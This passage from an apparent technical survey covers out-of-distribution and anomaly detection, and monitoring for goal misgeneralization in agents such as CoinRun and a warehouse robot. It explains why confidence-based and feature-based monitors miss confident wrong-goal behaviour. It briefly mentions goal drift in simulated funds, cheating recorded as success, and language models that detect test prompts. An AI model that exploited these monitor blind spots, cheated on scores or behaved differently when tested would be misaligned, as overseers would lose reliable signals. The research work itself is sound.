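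A perfect detector of unfamiliar classes would catch 20 of the errors. A perfect detector of any shift would catch 52, but it would also flag 48 foggy photographs that the classifier got right. Neither would catch the 45 errors on ordinary photographs.

The usual scoring rules can penalise a detector for catching an error. Zhang and colleagues count a blurred image of a dog as in-distribution if "dog" is a familiar class, and in their fuller tests a good detector should not flag it. If the classifier labels the image a cat, an alarm would help the user, but the benchmark would count it as a false positive.

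*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes the more basic criticism that a classifier trained only on familiar classes can't be expected to recognise unfamiliar ones, so no scoring rule based on its features or confidence will reliably detect them.

In one experiment, a network trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. Its training hadn't required it to tell dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped, and detection by Mahalanobis distance achieved an AUROC of only 0.537. Another test estimated the best that any feature-based detector could do with ImageNet networks, by training a linear classifier directly on the features of both ordinary and shifted images. Even after training on shifted images, the classifier couldn't fully separate the harder collections from ordinary images. A more flexible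 classifier might have done somewhat better, so the estimate isn't a strict limit.

Irrelevant features obscured useful information where the features contained it. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But Li and colleagues needed examples of the shifted images to find those directions, and the best directions for one collection made detection worse on others.

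Confidence-based detectors measure uncertainty about which familiar label is right, not whether the input is unfamiliar. They can therefore flag an ordinary photograph that is ambiguous and miss an unfamiliar object whose features closely match one familiar class. Li and colleagues found that larger models, ensembles and extra training on outliers did not remove this mismatch.

The detectors can still be useful despite these objections. Li and colleagues themselves say that the methods sometimes get reasonable results on benchmarks. Uncertainty about the label is also close to the right quantity for catching wrong answers, since a classifier is more likely to be wrong about an ambiguous photograph, whether or not the photograph is out of distribution. But the detectors miss confident mistakes on unfamiliar objects, whether they are used to find out-of-distribution inputs or wrong answers.

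Jaziri and colleagues agree that classifiers confuse the two kinds of uncertainty, and add that a single score can't identify what has changed. They prove that, under mild conditions, different shifts can produce identical distributions of scores. In their experiments, standard detectors separated ordinary images from shifted ones well, but the scores for different shifts overlapped heavily. They instead take several measurements from a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images step by step. This method matched or beat leading detectors and could also classify the shift. That would help an operator choose a response, such as cleaning the lens if images are blurred or collecting new training data if a new class has appeared.

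### Detectors in a system's life

Hodge and colleagues describe where detection fits in the development and use of safety-critical systems. Engineers first specify the operational design domain and the safety requirements for each learned component. They then collect data and train the model, and independent testers verify it. In operation, a monitor runs alongside the model, checks whether the design assumptions still hold, and logs violations. Engineers need this log to maintain the *safety case*, the documented argument that the system is acceptably safe. They also need an update strategy that specifies how to respond immediately to an alarm, assess its impact and correct the cause.

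If an input lies outside the design domain, the system should stop or hand over control. If it lies inside the domain but is missing from the training data, engineers should add more data. Hodge and colleagues also describe gaps that arise from training itself. For example, the data may include a traffic sign that the model still can't recognise because of the chosen settings. A detector that measures distance from the training data is unlikely to flag that sign, so engineers have to find such gaps by testing the model.

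### Anomalies for agents

*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *sensory anomalies*, which change what an agent observes (such as dust settling on a camera lens), from *semantic anomalies*, which change the environment's dynamics (such as a floor becoming slippery). *DEEDEE* (2025) uses the same terms.

Many tests add fresh random noise at every step, but dust causes the same error again and again. Nasvytis and colleagues imitate this with noise that depends on its previous value, Yₜ = φYₜ₋₁ + εₜ, where εₜ is a new random disturbance and φ is a constant such as 0.95. The leading detectors of the time failed to identify such anomalies. One remedy is to accumulate evidence with a *cumulative sum*:

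gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + eₜ − ν − k)

Here eₜ is the current error, ν is its usual average and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. Suppose a robot normally misjudges a shelf's position by an average of 1 centimetre, and dust raises that average to 2. With k = 0.5, the sum grows by about 0.5 per step and reaches a threshold of 5 after about ten steps, even though no single error is alarming.

The performance of a cumulative-sum detector depends heavily on which error it accumulates. Nasvytis and colleagues greatly shortened the time to detection by applying one to the scores of their own detector. In tests by Mittag and colleagues, a cumulative-sum detector had an average AUROC of 0.495, no better than guessing.

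Those tests used an agent that had learned to land a simulated spacecraft. Mittag and colleagues fitted eight detectors to 30 normal flights, then introduced nine kinds of anomaly at step 166 of flights lasting up to 500 steps. The table shows five of the anomalies, with the results of the detector that had the highest AUROC for each. Shifted steps count as positive.

| Anomaly | AUROC | FPR95 | Average steps to alarm |
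|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on every sensor | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Engine control stuck on one action | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| Stronger or weaker response to all actions | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Delayed observations | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Changed effect of the main engine only | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |

A value of 334 in the last column means that the detector never raised an alarm. The third row shows that a detector can rank anomalies well and still be of little use in operation. That detector predicts the next state and scores the prediction error. Its alarm threshold was the highest score on a set of normal flights, and few anomalous steps exceeded it. A lower threshold would cause more false alarms. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 99% of normal 500-step flights would contain at least one.

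An evaluator also has to compare normal and anomalous behavior at similar times. One detector appeared to have an AUROC of 0.901, but it was largely responding to differences between early and late stages of a flight. When Mittag and colleagues compared anomalous steps with the same steps of normal flights, its AUROC fell to 0.539.

### Why a moved coin can escape detection

None of these nine anomalies moves the agent's goal. Moving the coin in CoinRun, the platform game in which agents ran past it, also doesn't fit Nasvytis and colleagues' definitions well. The agent still sees the level accurately, and its actions have their usual effects. If the layout counts as part of the state, only the starting state has changed.

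One reason to expect an ordinary detector to miss the change is that each picture looks almost normal, with a familiar coin among familiar platforms. Suppose a detector uses the squared Mahalanobis distance over 1,000 independent, normally distributed features, each with a standard deviation of 1. For ordinary pictures, the squared distance averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. If the moved coin shifts five features by 2 standard deviations each, the average rises by only 5 × 2² = 20. A picture with a moved coin would then score higher than an ordinary one about 62% of the time. A detector restricted to those five features would separate the pictures almost perfectly, but its designers would have to know which five to use.

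Monitoring for low confidence can also miss an objective failure because the policy may be fully confident about its next action. For example, an agent that has learned to move right will confidently keep doing so when a coin appears halfway along the level, because the coin doesn't affect its choice.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this directly in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). They trained one agent with the coin always at the right-hand end and a second agent, the expert, with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels in which the coin had been moved. Whenever a detector raised an alarm, the agent asked the expert for help and took the expert's action for that step.

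Five of the detectors used the agent's action probabilities or logits, for example by asking for help when the highest probability was below a threshold. Trinh and colleagues set each threshold at a percentile of the values seen in training. When 20% of training steps fell below the threshold, the agent asked for help in about 20% of steps on the new levels, and results were similar at other percentiles. Overall, the agent was about as confident on the new levels as in training. A detector that flags shifted steps no more often than ordinary ones does no better than guessing at telling them apart.

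The agent asked for help too late. It asked most often at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it reached the coin on the way.

Trinh and colleagues also tried Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map ordinary observations into the smallest possible sphere and scores new ones by their distance from its centre. It was barely better than the confidence scores when applied to the raw pictures. It did better on the agent's internal features, but the resulting requests for help showed no relation to the appearance of the coin.

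The agent got the coin more often with every method than it did without help. But an agent that asked for help equally often but at random times clearly outperformed the confidence methods and roughly matched Deep SVDD on internal features. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from the expert's actions rather than from detecting when to ask.

The pictures contained enough information to do better. Trinh and colleagues trained two further policies on the test levels themselves to choose between the agent and the expert. The policy using raw pictures called the expert in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy using the agent's internal features called the expert more often without the coin (13.4%) than with it (6.1%), and mostly near ledges. Both got the coin more often than the expert alone, but neither is a practical detector, because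 both need training on the shift they are supposed to detect.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal features don't represent the coin, which would explain why detectors based on those features failed. Their evidence is indirect, however. A policy trained to earn reward may not use information that is present, and they examined only the features just before the agent's choice of action. Training a probe to locate the coin at each layer would be a better test.

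### Asking for help in other environments

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 19 environments, including mazes, video games and robot manipulation. It also added a penalty for using help. For each step under the expert's control, the agent loses α times the expert's average reward per step. If that average is 0.1 and α is 0.5, the agent loses 0.05 per step of help.

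The agent has no access to the expert or the test tasks before deployment, so it can't use them to choose when to ask. Danesh and colleagues instead simulated the situation by training a deliberately weak agent on a few tasks and having the original agent act as the expert. They then chose the threshold for asking that worked best for this pair. The method needs a rough estimate of how badly the original agent will do on the new tasks, since the weak agent should perform about as badly.

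No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments, and asking at random beat more sophisticated methods in several. Confidence scores significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments. CoinRun was among the games, but its test levels differed in difficulty, not in the position of the coin. The results therefore mainly concern agents that lack the skill for a new task, and confidence scores could well be better at detecting a lack of skill than a wrong goal.

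Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that an agent could ask an expert for help if developers can't train it before deployment on any situation where the intended goal and a wrong one call for different actions. On the evidence so far, this helps if the expert is often available, but the agent can't be relied on to ask when its goal leads it to act wrongly.

### Checking outcomes against the intended goal

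The most direct way to catch an objective failure is to measure whether the system achieves what its designers wanted. A scale under the warehouse bin could register each delivery. If the robot normally succeeds 97% of the time and failures are independent, the chance that three given deliveries in a row all miss is only about 1 in 37,000. After three straight misses, the team would know that something had changed and could start to diagnose the failure from where the parcels ended up.

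Arike and colleagues (2025) and Menon and colleagues (2026) detected goal drift in experiments with simulated investment funds by comparing investments with instructions. The comparison worked because the instructions stated one goal and every purchase was easy to classify.

Outcome checks detect a failure only after it has happened, which is acceptable for a misplaced parcel but not for an irreversible action. They also depend on measuring the outcome correctly. In the test behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, for example, a monitor that checked only the scores would have recorded cheating as success.

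### Models trained to disagree

An ordinary ensemble is bad at detecting a wrong goal if all its members have learned the same proxy. For example, an ensemble of CoinRun agents like those of Shah and colleagues would mostly agree on running past the coin.

A possible remedy is to train models to differ. Developers could train two models, f₁ and f₂, to minimise

L(f₁) + L(f₂) − λ·D(f₁, f₂)

where L is the loss on the training data, D measures how much the models disagree on unlabelled examples from new situations, and λ sets the weight of disagreement. Both models must fit the training data, but they gain by interpreting it differently. One robot might learn to seek the bin and the other the corner. If they later choose different destinations, the monitor can stop the delivery and ask a person which is right.

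The unlabelled examples must include situations in which the two goals lead to different actions. If the bin is in the corner in every example, the models can disagree only about irrelevant matters, such as which aisle to take.

A related result suggests that unlabelled situations can help. In 2023, Armstrong and colleagues let an agent trained with their company's method, ACE, continue learning without reward information on CoinRun levels where the coin had been moved. The agent went back for the coin in a situation where a standard agent stayed stuck at the wall. The experiment changed how the agent learned but did not test disagreement as an alarm, so the case for such an alarm still rests mainly on the argument.

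### Probes as runtime alarms

A monitor could also read a system's internal activity while it runs. For the robot, the team could train a probe to predict the destination from the network's activity, then compare the prediction with the bin's recorded position. If the two differed, an alarm could sound before the robot set the parcel down.

This works only if the network represents its destination. The maze-solving network that researchers steered in 2023 had channels that tracked the cheese and influenced the route. A CoinRun agent that has only a habit of moving right may not represent a destination, and if Trinh and colleagues are right about its internal features, probing those features wouldn't reveal the coin either.

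The 2026 experiments that probed language models for information about their goals, or for signs that a prompt was a test, have not yet produced a goal detector. The probes for test prompts exceeded an AUROC of 0.7 at the best layer, but 0.7 would be too low for a practical alarm. At 0.7, if the scores for both classes follow bell curves of equal width, a probe that catches 95% of target cases would also flag about 82% of the others.

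Probes also need labelled examples. If the team labels destinations only while the bin stands in the corner, "heading for the bin" and "heading for the corner" will have the same label, and the probe could confuse them as the robot did. The team would have to move the bin to get examples that separate the two. Because the probe is itself a learned model, it may still fail in parts of the warehouse from which the team has no examples.
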